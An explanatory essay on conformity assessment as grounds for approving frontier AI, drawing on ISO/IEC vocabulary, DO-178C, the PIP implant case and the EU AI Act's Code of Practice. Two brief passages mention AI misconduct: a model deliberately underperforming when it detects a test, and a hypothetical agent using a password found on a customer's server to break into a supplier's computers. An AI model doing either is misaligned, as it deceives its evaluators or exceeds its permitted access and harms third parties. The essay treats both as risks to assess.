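# Conformity assessment of frontier AI systems: standards, service experience and testing as grounds for approval

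## What conformity assessment is and what it would approve in frontier AI

Conformity assessment is the demonstration that a product, process, service, organisation or person fulfils specified requirements. These requirements are stated needs or expectations, usually set out in a standard, law or contract. Both definitions follow *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), the joint vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Toys, machinery, medical devices and radio equipment sold in the European Union go through some form of conformity assessment.

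Frontier AI systems are a newer candidate for conformity assessment. A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, together with the tools and safeguards around it. An authority with the power to approve such a system's training or release would need grounds for approval, and developers can offer compliance with standards, test results or a good record in service. How far any of these can justify approval depends first on what an assessment establishes and what exactly the authority would be approving.

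### How an assessment runs

Suppose, for example, that a standard for bicycle helmets sets two requirements. The chin strap must hold under a given load, and the peak deceleration of a dummy head inside the helmet must stay below a limit when a laboratory drops the helmet onto a steel block at a set speed.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide for people who design assessment schemes, divides the work into successive functions. In *selection*, the assessor plans what to examine (for helmets, for example, which sizes, how many and from which batches). *Determination* is gathering the facts, here through drop tests and strap pulls. In the *review*, somebody checks whether the sample was suitable, the laboratory followed the method and the results are sufficient. The *decision* is whether the helmet has been shown to meet the requirements. If it has, a statement of conformity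 is issued, which is called *attestation*. Where the object or its production can change over time, the scheme may add *surveillance*, which repeats some of the work at intervals to keep the statement valid.

The drop test ruins the helmet, so nobody will wear the ones the laboratory tested. The statement of conformity covers the whole product line by inference from those samples, and the inference holds only as long as the factory keeps making helmets alike. Every copy of a given version of an AI model is identical, but the requests and situations it meets vary, so the assessor has to infer from a few tested cases how the model will behave in the many others.

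Several activities can supply the facts or the statement, and people tend to confuse them in everyday speech. This table paraphrases the definitions in the 2020 vocabulary and adds illustrative AI examples.

| Activity | What it establishes | Bicycle helmet | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | One or more characteristics of the object, by a set procedure | Peak deceleration in the drop test | Share of dangerous requests that the model refuses |
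| Inspection | Whether the object conforms, on examination and, for general requirements, on professional judgement | An engineer checks shell, padding and strap for defects | A security expert examines how well a training environment is sealed off from the internet |
| Audit | How far the object fulfils requirements fixed beforehand, on evidence weighed objectively | The factory's production records | The developer's records of safety reviews and of who signed them |
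| Certification | A third party's statement that the object fulfils the requirements | A certificate for the helmet model | A certificate for a model version or a management system |
| Accreditation | A third party's statement that an assessment body is competent and impartial | Accreditation of the test laboratory | Accreditation of a firm that evaluates AI models |

A laboratory may report a test result, such as the deceleration, and leave others to decide whether it is good enough.

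The vocabulary also classifies assessments by who performs them. A maker that drop-tests its own helmets performs a first-party assessment, and any statement of conformity it issues is called a declaration. A bicycle-hire company that tests helmets before ordering them performs a second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in them. A laboratory performs a third-party assessment if it is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the helmets.

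Two notes in the ISO/IEC text matter for AI. Under one note, an outside consultant who acts for the maker and under its control counts as first-party, so a developer that hires a firm to attack its model and directs the work has not obtained a third-party assessment. The other note lists consumer protection regulators among the bodies that represent users, which makes their assessments second-party. A government institute that tests models on the public's behalf would arguably be second-party too, even if it is independent of the developer.

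Independent assessment of AI is still a small industry. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and wrote that third-party firms made up a relatively small portion of it. The assessors also need oversight. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain that private bodies in the EU assess products, and a single national accreditation body in each member state, a non-profit public authority, assesses and monitors those bodies.

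### Conforming, safe, approved

A helmet conforms if it meets a set of written requirements, and it is safe if the risk of injury to the people who wear it on the road is low enough to accept. Whether an authority may approve it is a separate question. A 2019 draft of the ISO/IEC vocabulary defined approval as permission to market or use a product, service or process for stated purposes or under stated conditions.

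A helmet can conform to a standard and still be unsafe. Suppose the standard tests only straight drops, but riders mostly hit the road at an angle. A helmet whose shell grips the asphalt and twists the rider's head could pass every test and still injure people. Similarly, if the standard for an AI model requires it to refuse every request on a list of dangerous requests in English, a model that refuses them all conforms, even if it answers the same requests in Portuguese.

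Requirements can be general or detailed, and the ISO/IEC draft of 2025 gives "safe to use" as an example of a general one. If safety itself is the requirement, the assessor has to judge what is safe, and the certificate is only as reliable as that judgement. The same draft recommends that, where possible, requirements specify results with limiting values and tolerances, so that different assessors reach the same answer. This precision makes assessments consistent, but a system can then meet the requirements and still be unsafe in use.

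The EU's AI Act explicitly provides for high-risk AI systems that comply with it but still present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's page on this provision, *Article 82*, a national authority that finds such a system requires the operator to take corrective measures within a set time, and the Commission then decides whether those measures were justified.

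Approval is also distinct from safety. The US Food and Drug Administration explains in *Is It Really 'FDA Approved'?* that approving a new drug means it has found that the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended use, so an approved drug can still have serious side effects. When it authorises a tobacco product, it certifies only that the applicant has met the legal requirements for selling it, and it considers no tobacco product safe. Dietary supplements are sold without approval, although their makers must ensure that they are safe. An authority that approves something has therefore weighed benefits, law and alternatives as well as risk, and a reader who learns only that a product is "approved" does not know which of these was decisive.

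The official vocabulary does not always separate conformity from approval. The 2025 draft lists approvals, permissions and licences as forms of a statement of conformity, while the 2020 text notes that such a statement gives no legal guarantee by itself. Here, conformity means that the object fulfils the written requirements, safety means that its risk is acceptably low, and approval means that an authority permits a stated activity.

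### What there is to approve

Developers build a frontier model in two broad phases. In *pre-training*, a program feeds a neural network an enormous body of text, code and images and adjusts the network's numerical weights until the network predicts the next fragment of text well. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The resulting model has wide knowledge but does not consistently follow instructions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights so that highly rated behaviour becomes more frequent. The scores may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether code runs.

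Many of these tasks involve tools, so the model executes code, searches files or browses web pages while it learns. If the training environment is not fully isolated, the model can do damage outside it before release. An authority might therefore want a say over training as well as sale.

*Internal deployment* is use by the developer's staff, who may have the model write software or run experiments, including experiments for its successor. It often begins before release, with fewer restrictions than customers face. *External deployment* makes the model available to customers or the public through an app, a programming interface or published weights, which nobody can recall. The stages overlap, because staff may use an intermediate version while reinforcement learning continues, and developers keep updating a model after its release.

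At any of these points, the authority could approve either a product or the developer's practices. The product would be a model version, meaning one fixed set of weights with its tools and safeguards. The practices are how the developer trains, contains, tests and monitors its models. Product regulation includes both kinds of approval. The technical report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes the procedures, called modules and lettered A to H, from which EU product laws draw. Protective equipment in the middle risk category, such as bicycle helmets, goes through modules B and C. An outside body examines the design or a specimen and certifies the type, and the manufacturer then controls its own production to match. Under module H, the outside body assesses the manufacturer's quality system for design and production, without anyone certifying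 a specimen.

Medical software shows why assessors might prefer the second approach. CEN and CENELEC report that, under the EU's former medical device directives, assessment bodies expected software makers to submit to full quality assurance even where the law let makers choose product checks instead. Nobody can test software exhaustively, so the assessors checked whether the maker used state-of-the-art processes to develop it and to monitor it after sale. The current regulations no longer make full quality assurance mandatory, but CEN and CENELEC know of no software maker that has chosen otherwise.

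The argument for assessing the process also applies to frontier models, perhaps with more force, since no engineer writes their behaviour line by line. But assessing the process gives assurance only if people know which processes yield a safe product. That condition is easier to meet for medical software than for frontier training, where much of that knowledge is still in dispute. A frontier model can turn out safe or dangerous however careful its developer was. The US drug regulator approves products. It inspects factories, often as part of a product application, but does not approve them independently.

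For frontier AI, the choice of what to assess depends partly on when the developer seeks approval. An evaluator can freeze and examine a version submitted for release, but if the developer is asking to continue training, the weights will keep changing, so the authority must rely heavily on how the developer works. ISO/IEC's list of possible objects of assessment allows combinations, so an approval could cover both the version and the developer's practices.

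### The running example: Model A and Model B

The following case is hypothetical, and so are all its figures.

- A developer released Model A six months ago, counted here as 180 days. Model A answers questions and carries out short tasks while a user watches.
- It handles 10 million conversations a day, or 1.8 billion over the whole period.
- A *serious failure* is an event in which the system's output or action contributes materially to a death or a serious injury, or in which the system enters a computer system that it has no permission to enter.
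- The developer has confirmed no serious failure of Model A.
- Model B, the successor, has finished pre-training and the first part of its reinforcement learning. The developer means to sell it as an agent that works alone for hours with access to a customer's files and tools.

The developer asks an authority for permission to continue the training run of Model B and, some months later, to release it. The authority is also hypothetical. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, the AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for systems it classes as high-risk, based on their area of use or the regulated product they belong to. Training a very capable general-purpose model does not by itself trigger that requirement.

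The developer could argue from compliance that Model B is safe enough: it followed recognised standards when it trained, contained, tested and monitored the model, an auditor confirmed this, and developers who follow those standards produce models that are safe enough. Some laws give such arguments official weight through a presumption of conformity, under which whoever follows a recognised standard counts as meeting the law until someone shows otherwise. A sceptic could accept the auditor's finding and still question whether the standards address the ways in which a frontier model can do serious harm, and whether the measures they prescribe work.

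Test results would support a claim about Model B itself. Evaluators gave it tasks in which a serious failure could have occurred, and none did. If the tasks resembled the work customers will give it, and if the model behaves in service as it did in testing, serious failures in service should be rare. The developer's request to continue training also depends on the results still holding after that training, which will alter the intermediate version the evaluators tested.

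The developer can also cite Model A's record of 1.8 billion conversations without a confirmed serious failure. These come from real use by customers, and no test programme could imitate use on that scale. To apply the record to Model B, the developer has to claim that it would have learned of serious failures in Model A, that Model B resembles Model A in whatever kept Model A safe, and that the two models will meet a similar mix of requests and conditions. The last claim is hard to sustain because the developer plans to sell Model B as an unattended agent.

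## Approval by compliance with standards

The developer of Model B argues that the authority should accept compliance with standards as a ground for approval. Its argument has three premises.

1. *Sufficiency*: every system that falls within the standard's scope and meets the standard has an acceptably low risk.
2. *Scope*: Model B falls within the standard's scope.
3. *Compliance*: an assessor has correctly established that Model B meets the standard.
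4. Therefore, Model B is acceptably safe.

If the premises are true, the conclusion must be too, so a sceptic has to dispute at least one premise. With a bicycle helmet, for example, the drop test may leave out angled impacts (sufficiency), somebody may wear the helmet on a motorcycle (scope), or the factory may have sent the laboratory better helmets than it sells (compliance).

Regulators usually decide in advance, when they recognise a standard, that meeting it is enough to show compliance with the rules it covers. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* describes a typical case. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, accepted a specification from the standards body ASTM as a way to show compliance with 65 sections of its rules for small aeroplanes. It declined to accept some provisions on loss of control for general use, and manufacturers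 may propose other methods. A manufacturer using the accepted provisions must show that they apply to its aeroplane and that the aeroplane meets them, but it need not argue that they are sufficient.

### What different standards can show

The ASTM specification includes *product-performance* requirements, which limit what the product does. For example, a pilot using normal control inputs during a stall must be able to keep certain single-engine aeroplanes from rolling or turning more than 20 degrees. An aeroplane that passes can be controlled this way, at least under the test conditions.

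A *test-method standard* specifies how to measure something. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, gives the example of ED-14H, which covers environmental conditions and test procedures for airborne equipment. Laboratories that follow the same method should get comparable results, but someone still has to decide which results are good enough.

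A *process standard* sets requirements for how engineers design, build and check the product. A *management-system standard* covers how the organisation assigns responsibility for safety, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. A company can run an exemplary management system and still consistently turn out a bad product.

For Model B, a performance standard might cap the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, and a test-method standard might specify how evaluators choose those requests and score the answers. A process standard might require a security review of every training environment before use. A management-system standard might require an executive with the power to halt the training run. Only the cap directly limits Model B's behaviour, and setting it requires knowing what share is low enough.

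Standards for safety-critical software mostly regulate process. According to the textbook chapter *The Use of Formal Methods*, this is partly because engineers cannot assess software risk statistically at anything like the level that safety demands. The sufficiency premise then has to justify the inference from good work to a safe product.

### How DO-178C works

The best-known process standard for software is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, a US standards body, wrote it jointly with EUROCAE, which publishes the same text under the name ED-12C. The first version of the standard appeared in 1982 and the current one in December 2011. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* explains that for about two decades, compliance with the previous version, DO-178B, was the primary way to obtain approval for software on commercial aeroplanes.

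No law requires manufacturers to follow the standard for airborne software. The FAA advises that conformity is one acceptable way to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations. The standard also permits other methods of meeting its objectives if the certifier agrees.

Software that could do more harm requires more work from its developer. A separate safety assessment of the aircraft assigns each piece of software a level from A to E, according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have. Each level has a set of *objectives* that the developer must show have been met. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the number of objectives for Levels A to D.

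| Level | Worst effect of misbehaviour | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None on safety | 0 | No requirement |

To see what the objectives involve, suppose the designers of an aircraft want a warning when it flies low with its landing gear up. This becomes a system requirement, which the software team refines into a *high-level requirement*: the software shall sound the warning if the altitude is below 500 feet and the gear is up. At Level C and above, the team also writes *low-level requirements*, detailed enough for a programmer to work from. The programmer then writes the code.

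*Traceability* means that a reviewer can follow the links between these stages in both directions. From a system requirement, the reviewer can find the code that implements it and the test that checks it. The reviewer can also trace each line of code back to the requirement it serves, and so find lines that serve none and may do something nobody requested.

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. A single test at 400 feet with the gear up runs every statement in the warning, which is enough for Level C. Level B also requires a test in which the decision is false, so the testers add a case at 600 feet with the gear up, where the warning stays silent. A program that omitted the gear check would still pass both tests. Level A also requires the tests to show that each condition changes the outcome by itself, so the testers add a third case at 400 feet with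 the gear down, where the faulty program sounds a false alarm.

*Independence* means that someone other than an item's author verifies it. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) list ten objectives that require independence at Level B, covering requirements, algorithms, source code and other items, in addition to independent checks of test coverage. In their analysis, everything Level A adds to Level B serves to raise confidence in the evidence.

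None of these checks would reveal that 500 feet is too low for the crew to react.

### Whether compliance produces safety

Holloway and Graydon, of NASA's Langley Research Center, tried to find out why meeting DO-178C's objectives should make software safe. The document contains few reasons, so they rebuilt the reasoning as an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links claims to evidence. Where they found no reason in the text or its official commentary, they did not invent one.

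The main argument at Level D is that the software is correct because its high-level requirements properly refine the requirements that the aircraft's designers set for it, and because the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements. This correctness is then used to argue that the software is safe. A supporting argument bases confidence in the evidence on adequate planning, verification, version control, quality assurance and dealings with the regulator.

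A team can follow DO-178C faithfully and implement every requirement correctly, yet still produce unsafe software if the requirements are bad. Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C leaves the safety of the requirements to the separate safety assessment, which must identify the hazards, ensure that the requirements address them and assign the right software level. Software engineers who add requirements of their own must report them to the safety assessment process.

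So even in aviation, the sufficiency premise is defensible only as the claim that software that meets DO-178C is safe if somebody else has worked out what it must and must not do. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would serve an industry badly if its software developers write their own requirements. The developer of Model B does write its own requirements, unless the authority or some other body does the hazard analysis.

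The reconstruction also showed how little the document explains. At Level D, developers must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and can be traced. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation of why this is enough for Level D when higher levels demand more, so they could only record that it is sufficient. The committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less on the reasons, and least of all on which objectives belonged to which level.

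The objectives may still be right, since experienced engineers can recognise a practice that prevents trouble without agreeing on how it does so. But the standard is hard to apply to another technology, because nobody can say which objectives are safe to drop or what would adequately replace them.

#### The record of civil aviation

The obvious reply is that software very rarely causes an airliner to crash. According to Rushby and colleagues, the Airbus A320 series alone had made more than 62 million flights by 2014. If compliance with these standards did nothing for safety, one might expect a worse record after decades of increasingly complex software.

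Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, find this argument unconvincing. Compliance and safe operation may go together because of a third factor, such as developers who take great care. Several participants in the 2014 workshop behind the paper thought that the best teams would build acceptably safe software without any standard. Nobody has measured the correlation, and doing so would be difficult because dangerous failures are so rare that many applications offer too little exposure to count them, several versions of a standard may have been in use over the years, and anecdotes suggest that some assessors are lenient. A standard that worked for older systems might also work less well for more autonomous ones.

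Aircraft safety also depends on trained pilots, backup systems, maintenance, accident investigation and the separate safety assessment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) attributes it to engineering decisions throughout development, of which testing is only one part. Aviation's safety record is therefore good evidence that an industry can follow DO-178C and produce safe software, but weak evidence that another industry would get the same result by adopting the document alone.

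Could researchers find out what the standard itself contributes? They would first have to say what it means for a standard to "work". Graydon and Holloway collect four proposals:

- It limits the uncertainty in a claim about the software's behaviour or safety.
- It prevents or catches particular mistakes.
- It makes developers more competent, or keeps incompetent ones out.
- It gives certifiers leverage to demand a safer design.

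On the last view, even a vague standard could work, as long as the assessor can recognize a dangerous system and has the power to refuse to approve it.

The most direct study would count the safety-related defects found after release in programs built to different standards. However, companies are reluctant to disclose such data, and the programs will differ in more than the standard used. Experiments give firmer answers to narrower questions. A researcher can plant errors in code and count how many the reviewers find, but the reviewers are volunteers with little time, and a technique may work only in combination with others. Researchers can also test necessary conditions, such as whether different assessors interpret the same objective in the same way. Disagreement would show a problem with the standard, but a standard that assessors interpret consistently may still fail for some other reason.

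Graydon and Holloway therefore call reliance on these standards an unplanned experiment, in which developers build the software and learn only later whether it is safe.

#### From good practice to a probability

Most of the work under DO-178C consists of examining requirements, designs and code, none of which yields a failure rate. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certification might nevertheless be rational because this work gives confidence that the software has no faults of the kind that could cause a given failure.

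Let *p* be the probability that the software is free of such faults, and *q* the probability that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. The probability of *n* independent flights without failure is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The first term does not depend on the number of flights. Suppose *p* is 0.99, a faulty program would fail once in a million flights, and the fleet will make 100 million flights. The second term is then practically zero, but the chance that the fleet completes its service life without a failure is 99 per cent. With no confidence that the program is free of faults, that chance would be practically zero.

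Regulators also want protection in case the software does have a fault. Flight tests before certification might supply a thousand flights, far too few to support a prediction about hundreds of millions. Rushby and colleagues argue that the regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months or so, when the fleet is small. If those months pass without failure, that record supports a prediction about the next period, with a larger fleet.

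This is the most persuasive account of how standards could justify approval, but in 2014 it was still a hypothesis, and nobody had established *p* for DO-178C. The authors proposed asking certifiers questions such as how many of 100 systems that met a certain group of objectives might ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. They also proposed counting systems that had never shown such failures, and acknowledged that both approaches have weaknesses.

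The developer of Model B would struggle to defend any substantial value of *p*. If *p* is zero, only the second term remains, and it shrinks with use. For example, if Model B had a one-in-a-billion chance of a serious failure in each conversation and handled 1.8 billion conversations, as Model A did in its 180 days, its chance of having no serious failure would be about 17 per cent.

### Whether the system falls within the standard's scope

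The developer cannot earn a higher *p* for Model B by applying DO-178C, because the standard assumes that people write software to meet requirements, and a neural network is not made this way.

To train a network to find the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera, engineers collect labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts several million weights until the network's answers match the labels. The network might be required to find the runway in rain from three kilometres away. A reviewer will find no part of the network that implements "in rain" the way one line checked the landing gear, because each weight may affect the answer to many different pictures, and nobody chose its value with rain in mind.

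The program that runs the network is ordinary code, and a reviewer can trace it to a requirement to carry out the network's calculations. This does not show whether the network recognises runways correctly, because that behaviour depends on its learned weights. Structural coverage loses most of its meaning for the same reason. The code repeats the same few arithmetic operations, so a single image may exercise nearly every line.

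DO-178C's route from correctness to safety also needs requirements that completely describe correct behaviour. Engineers use a trained network largely because they cannot write down, pixel by pixel, what a runway looks like. Model B is much harder to specify. Its developer can list things that the model must never do, but it has no complete description of correct behaviour for an agent that takes on whatever work a customer sets it.

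The aviation industry reached a similar conclusion about its own, much narrower systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis from the engineering standards body SAE International, set out to establish how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. SAE prepared it with EUROCAE in a joint committee formed in 2019. Certification requires every function to be traceable, as Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains, and when a function is learned, certification must also cover training data and unfamiliar operating conditions.

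#### The draft standard for machine learning

The same committee is writing a new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to its slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the current approach has a gap because the machine develops the low-level design, and nobody can trace that design directly to functional needs.

The draft keeps the conventional process for most of the aircraft but sets separate requirements for the learned part, the *machine learning constituent*, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. These requirements cover performance, data quality and the development process, and compensate for the missing traceability. The slides treat safety in machine learning as meeting set performance thresholds, with some error accepted. Assurance therefore relies more on data and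 tests than it does for handwritten code.

The committee has severely limited the scope of the standard's first issue. It covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that do not continue learning in operation. For airborne software it applies only up to Level C, so a developer cannot use it if the hazard assessment assigns a higher level. It also excludes information security and human factors.

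Work on ED-324 has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. An earlier version of EUROCAE's working-group page gave the end of 2025 as the publication date, and the committee's slides gave June 2026. As of October 2026, the current version of the page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

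The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, covering assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, as of September 2026 the agency had not yet responded to the public comments, and a second proposal will adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also extended its draft technical guidance to reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

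The limits of ED-324 show how far a cautious industry with long experience of certification is prepared to go, although the standard is not meant for general-purpose models. Model B would exceed those limits in several ways: its developer trains it partly by reinforcement learning; a serious failure could contribute to a death, which is above Level C on the aviation scale; and unauthorised entry into other computers is a security matter.

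Some safety engineers doubt that fixed standards suit frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn the arguments in safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting) into "hard standards", which they regard as rigid and static. They prefer arguments that the developer adapts to the context and keeps up to date over the system's life. This is a fair objection to a checklist, but a standard can also fix objectives and leave the methods open, as DO-178C does. Assessors must then use more judgement, which gives them more room to disagree.

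Conventional software standards can apply to part of the developer's request, because people write the programs that isolate the training environment, block its connections to the internet and record what the model does there. A reviewer can trace this code to its requirements, and testers can measure coverage. Compliance could then support the narrow claim that the isolation works as specified, which is relevant to the decision on continuing the training run. Whether the specification covers every way out of the environment again has to be checked in the hazard analysis, which may miss some dangers.

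### Whether the assessor correctly established compliance

Even a sound standard that fits the system gives no assurance if the assessor is wrong about compliance. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) say that an effective standard must make its requirements clear to developers and allow assessors to determine compliance objectively. DO-178C does not fully meet these criteria. It requires accurate requirements without defining accuracy, and it expects the developer's records to be complete but has no objective that directly demands proof of this. Holloway and Graydon suspect that such gaps help explain why companies report differences between assessors.

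Dishonesty is a more serious problem than honest disagreement. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), for example, made a product that was not what its certification implied.

PIP made silicone breast implants, which needed a European certificate before sale. It appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German *notified body* (a private organisation that a member state designates to assess products under EU law). TÜV Rheinland's tasks included auditing PIP's quality management system, examining the product's design and carrying out surveillance afterwards, according to National Law Review. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not comply with quality standards. Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) describes it as low-grade silicone used in place of medical grade.

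Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the discovery. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), PIP was by then insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, alleging that it had failed in its duties. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court what those duties were.

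The EU Court held in February 2017 that a notified body has no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records, as Scottish Legal News reported in *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. If there is evidence that a device may not comply, however, the notified body must take steps to ensure that the manufacturer follows the directive, according to Irish Legal News' report under the same title.

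The Court also confirmed that notified bodies act to protect the people who use the devices, but it left the bodies' liability to national law (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). A commercial court in Toulon had already found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, while the German courts that had ruled by 2015 had found it not liable, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

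For anyone who relies on a certificate, how much was checked matters more than who pays afterwards. An audit of a quality system can establish that a company has sound procedures and that the records shown to the auditor follow them, but not what is inside the implant. Finding that out requires analysing an implant from the production line or a hospital shelf, and the ruling meant that the notified body had no general duty to do so. The condition for further action also offers limited protection against fraud, since a company that deceives its auditor tries to hide any evidence that would trigger it.

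The authority in Model B's case can write stricter duties into its scheme. It could let the auditor arrive unannounced, read the original training logs instead of summaries, and question engineers without their managers. One form of substitution is easier to check for in AI than in silicone. An auditor with access to the developer's servers can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights in service and compare it with the fingerprint of the version the evaluators tested. The fingerprints will differ if even a single weight does. The auditor has no comparable way to discover a training incident that the developer left out of its logs.

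## The standards, codes and audits that apply to frontier developers

Several sets of written requirements already apply to companies like the developer of Model B, although it cannot borrow a standard from aviation. The most detailed come from the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires a conformity assessment before sale for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but not for general-purpose models, which include all frontier models. Developers of general-purpose models show compliance in other ways.

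### High-risk systems under the AI Act

A company that wants to sell a high-risk system must show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. It then affixes the CE mark, with which manufacturers declare that a product complies with EU law. Whether anybody else checks the system depends on its use. According to the European Commission's page *Article 43*, the Act as adopted in 2024 provides three routes:

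- For most of the listed uses, including education, employment and law enforcement, the company follows *internal control*. It assesses its own system, and no notified body takes part.
- For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the company may choose between internal control and a notified body, but only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If none exist, or the company has applied only part of a standard, a notified body must carry out the assessment.
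- For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the AI requirements become part of the product's existing assessment.

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the EU cites in its Official Journal. Following one gives a developer a presumption of conformity. *Common specifications* are requirements that the Commission adopts itself if the standards are late or inadequate. A maker of biometric systems that follows a harmonised standard may also do without an outside assessor. Much therefore depends on whether the people who wrote and recognised the standard were right to consider it sufficient.

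When a notified body takes part, it examines the company's quality management system and technical documentation, then monitors the quality system, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. TÜV Rheinland had much the same tasks at PIP. The Commission can extend this outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether the notified bodies have the capacity.

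The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, changed this article and others. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and the rest to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

If a recruitment firm builds an applicant-ranking tool on Model B, the tool needs a conformity assessment, but Model B does not.

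### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with *systemic risk*, meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to measure computing effort. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

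The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers. In its guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2025) encourages informal contact with the AI Office while a model is still in training. A developer does not need the Commission's consent to release a model, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

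Providers can show compliance by following the *Code of Practice*, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted with comments from companies, civil society and researchers. It appeared on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

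### The Code's safety chapter, step by step

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk and would govern most of what the developer of Model B does. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains ten commitments, ranging from making a general plan to reporting accidents.

The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which contains its rules for managing systemic risk. In it, the company specifies when during development it will run quick evaluations, for example after a certain amount of training computation. It also names the people responsible and estimates when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. At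 least once a year after release, the company reviews whether the framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it.

**Risk identification.** Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company also looks for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and writes scenarios of how each might come about. In one possible scenario for Model B, the agent is asked to fix a customer's server and uses a password it finds there to enter a supplier's computers.

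To analyse each risk, the company then gathers evidence from published research, past incidents, expert interviews and its own evaluations of the model. The evaluators must try to draw out the model's full capabilities, with tools and effort at least equal to those of the people who might misuse it. They must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Finally, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, either in figures or with a verbal score such as "moderate".

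**Acceptance.** The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it is. It judges the risk against *risk tiers*, which are defined mainly by what a model can do. A tier for Model B might begin where the agent can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's present capabilities. The company must also add a safety margin for errors in its evaluations and for safeguards that people may get around.

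A signatory of the Code sets the tiers itself, deciding both how dangerous its model is and how much danger is too much. It has to justify the tiers, and the AI Office can challenge the justification, but the Code does not specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe. By contrast, an aircraft maker that follows DO-178C gets its software level from a safety assessment with fixed categories of harm. A certificate that the developer of Model B has followed the Code therefore supports the claim that the developer made a reasoned decision to proceed, but the authority still has to determine whether the decision was right.

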